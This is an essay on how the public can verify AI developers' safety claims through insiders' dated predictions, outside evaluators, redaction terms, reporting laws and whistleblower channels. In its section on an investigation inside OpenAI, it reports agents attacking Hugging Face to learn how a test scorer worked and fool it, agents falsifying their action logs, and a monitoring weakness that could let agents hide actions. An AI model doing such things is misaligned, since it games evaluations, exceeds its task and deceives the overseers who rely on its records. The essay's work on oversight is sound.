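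Goldman thinks past records may be the best guide. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge it beforehand, but on the day anyone there can look up and see whether it was right. A layperson can likewise check an insider's old predictions about AI against what has since happened. Detailed predictions are the most informative because they are harder to get right by luck than yes-or-no predictions.

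Confidentiality leaves outsiders with an incomplete record of an insider's forecasts, since many may be in internal documents. Larkfield's engineer could partly solve this by writing down what she expects the next model to do, leaving the dated note with a lawyer, and publishing it once the company has made the relevant facts public. Listeners would also need to know how many notes she had left, because she could otherwise publish only the ones whose predictions came true.

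## Can outside evaluators check what insiders may not say?

An engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, may warn that its next model is "not ready" but be unable to publish the test logs that frightened her. But Larkfield can show the logs to an outside evaluator, which can repeat the tests and tell the public whether she is right. The public still has to take the evaluator's word for it, but the evaluator has seen the evidence, did not sell the model, and would damage its own reputation if later evidence proved it wrong.

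The evaluator usually signs a contract with Larkfield too, which can bring back the original problem. Suppose a listener who has heard the engineer's warning puts the chance of a serious hidden problem at 48%. The evaluator would find something alarming in 90% of cases where there is a problem and in 5% where there is none. If it can publish whatever it finds, an alarming report should raise the listener's estimate to 94%, and a reassuring one should lower it to 9%. Now suppose the contract lets Larkfield remove two-thirds of alarming findings without telling anyone. An alarming report still raises the estimate to 94%, but a reassuring one lowers it only to 40%.

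Larkfield's right to remove findings would do much less harm if the evaluator could say that something important was missing. If Larkfield removed only alarming findings, that notice would worry readers as much as the findings themselves. But companies also remove harmless trade secrets, so readers need to know what kind of information is missing and whether it affects the conclusions.

### Access and money

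An evaluator that can only send questions to a finished model can measure what the model does, but can't determine what happened during its training. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) also received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Records are the best way to check a claim about the past, and interviews help evaluators find out which records to ask for.

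An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may avoid upsetting that developer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered.

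Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR does not take payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the developer's models. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and even an unpaid evaluator can fear losing access.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much an evaluator can learn under a restrictive agreement. On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about its agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main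 model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for records.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and matched six more to an agent.

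This test is useful because an outsider normally cannot tell whether a company has shared a fair selection of its records. The result also counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company had planned only one two-day visit and could have refused to extend the investigation when the first transcripts turned out to be incomplete.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside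 their task. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified part of the record of their actions, for example by making one command look like another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they matter to anyone relying on a company's account of its own models, because the company may be reading logs that the models have altered.

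It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have published on its own. The outside report expanded on what OpenAI had told a security conference earlier in August, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the investigators, and acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis.

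OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR gave readers an outsider's assurance that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

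The limits on what the investigators could examine probably kept more information from the public than the redactions did. The investigators did not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR had itself called for investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

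Two admissions in the report should also make readers cautious. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. The second admission is credible because it weakens METR's own report, and it suggests that an investigator who did not need OpenAI's goodwill might have written a harsher one.

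### How much say developers have had

METR has previously told readers about developers' influence on its work. After its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said it had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said the cuts had not affected the conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

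In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Approval is a broader power than redaction because a company can withhold it over a conclusion it dislikes, even if the post contains no secrets. Readers of the notice therefore know that OpenAI could have used its power this way, though the notice does not show that it did.

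Readers learned less from a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, which METR and Redwood ran from 21 July to 11 August. The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

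Anthropic gave METR more room to comment on redactions in early 2026. For its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed the company's reasons for its cuts. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, METR says that the company had relied heavily on evidence it only summarised in public, and that METR had not judged whether leaving out the details was appropriate. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed a report could easily miss whether it had also assessed what was left out.

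The table sets these terms beside those that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed later in 2026.

| Work | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review the post and withhold approval | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Not what OpenAI had redacted |
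| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Whether OpenAI had redacted anything important |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, from October | Require narrowly defined redactions, but not veto findings | That it disagrees with a redaction |
| Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, agreed in November | Request redactions of confidential information | How the redactions limit its conclusions |

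### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a lasting basis, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A developer could also satisfy it with a much more limited evaluation than the one Altman promised.

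By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A source then said Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

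Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic does work with several independent evaluators, as it announced, but some are freer than others to contradict it.

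OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

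Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months but gave no starting date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, since an unfavourable document can also be commercially valuable.

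The rules on staff interviews are stricter. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives readers some protection. But if an employee said that a manager had ignored a failed test, Apollo would probably look for proof in the team's messages, and none of the four organisations has access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

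Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made that complaint about Slack and added that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed as its contact for METR, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI had signed voluntarily, but said they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had linked them to the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

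On paper, Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to what the two chief executives promised. Both companies can still decline to renew an arrangement, so neither has yet shown that it would keep an evaluator whose findings threatened a major product.

### Legal duties to report

Governments can obtain information that a company would rather not share with an evaluator. California's SB 53 requires developers to send quarterly risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

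The public learns little from these reports directly, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and names no company. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions.

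Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. Companies will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by inviting nobody, so auditors should be less afraid of writing a harsh report. But the problem found in Gujarat will remain if developers can choose and pay their own auditors. An audit may also establish only that a company followed its safety policy, in which case Larkfield could pass with a dangerous model if its policy was weak.

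The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

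Unlike METR, the Commission can investigate without an invitation. But it must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn only that it has opened an inquiry or imposed a fine. It also has to know what to ask for, and its powers are less certain over unreleased models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Leaks and security

Developers object that outside evaluators could leak valuable secrets. CNA reports that developers fear an evaluator's employees could take what they learn to a rival. Anthropic adds that some safety information would help malicious people.

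Practical precautions partly answer this objection. During the monitoring test, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. Developers also trust many of their own employees with the same secrets, and some of those employees later join competitors. A contract could bar an evaluator's staff from working for a competitor for a year, but this would make it harder to recruit qualified people.

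The hardest secrets to share are those that are also evidence of danger, such as a new model architecture. A source told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. One compromise would be to let one or two evaluators inspect such a design on the company's premises and publish only whether it makes monitoring harder. Competitors would learn something from that finding, but far less than they would from the design itself.

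### Releasing less than everything

An insider who cannot publish her evidence, and whose company has invited no evaluator, may still be able to reveal part of what she knows. The most direct route is reporting to a government body, when the law protects such reports. The report may stay secret, but if the agency later brings a case, it can publish evidence that the insider could not.

Psst, a non-profit that helps technology workers, lets people deposit concerns in a digital safe. If several people deposit similar concerns, its lawyers can connect them or help them take the matter further. This makes it easier to come forward, because nobody has to be the only accuser. The public learns nothing until there is a match, and may then learn only that two or more people separately reported the same problem.

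Matching works badly when few people know the secret. Suppose each witness independently has a 20% chance of depositing a concern. If 12 engineers saw a failed test, the chance that at least two will deposit it is about 73%. If only three saw it, the chance is about 10%. A match can also mislead if two people deposited the same rumour. An employee who puts confidential documents in the safe may also break her NDA by doing so.

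An advice service can help an insider learn what she may safely say. AIWI connects people with lawyers who work for free, and urges them to get advice before they raise a concern, even inside the company. The public benefits only indirectly, from disclosures that are more precise or better protected. Such a service fails if people contact it too late, or if a cautious lawyer persuades someone to withhold something she could lawfully have revealed.

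AIWI also found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders had spoken anonymously through journalists. In one, they said OpenAI had cut safety testing of major models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of them instead of the ones it released. An evaluator could check both claims against test records without learning who had made them. Insiders can still be identified if only a few employees could have known the information, or if the company can search its own messages for the source.

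Evaluators can offer staff similar protection through private interviews, which METR proposed in October as a condition for its work with developers. After interviewing a team of 12 at Larkfield, an evaluator could report that seven of them thought managers had overruled a serious safety objection. Readers would learn how widespread the concern was without learning any names or technical secrets. The method fails if managers choose the interviewees or can work out who said what. Interviewing the whole team would help, because then nobody would draw attention by attending.

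Former employees who post a dated statement that they have signed no secret agreement could add that they are free to criticise the company and would not lose their shares for doing so. Readers could then take a lack of criticism as stronger evidence that they have none to make.

A signed statement that someone is not under a secret agreement reveals nothing about the models, and a person who is under one might sign falsely to avoid suspicion. If only a few people sign, a missing signature also means little, because most of the others may never have heard of the idea. It would mean much more if a company gave every departing employee the same statement and promised in writing not to penalize anyone who refused to sign.
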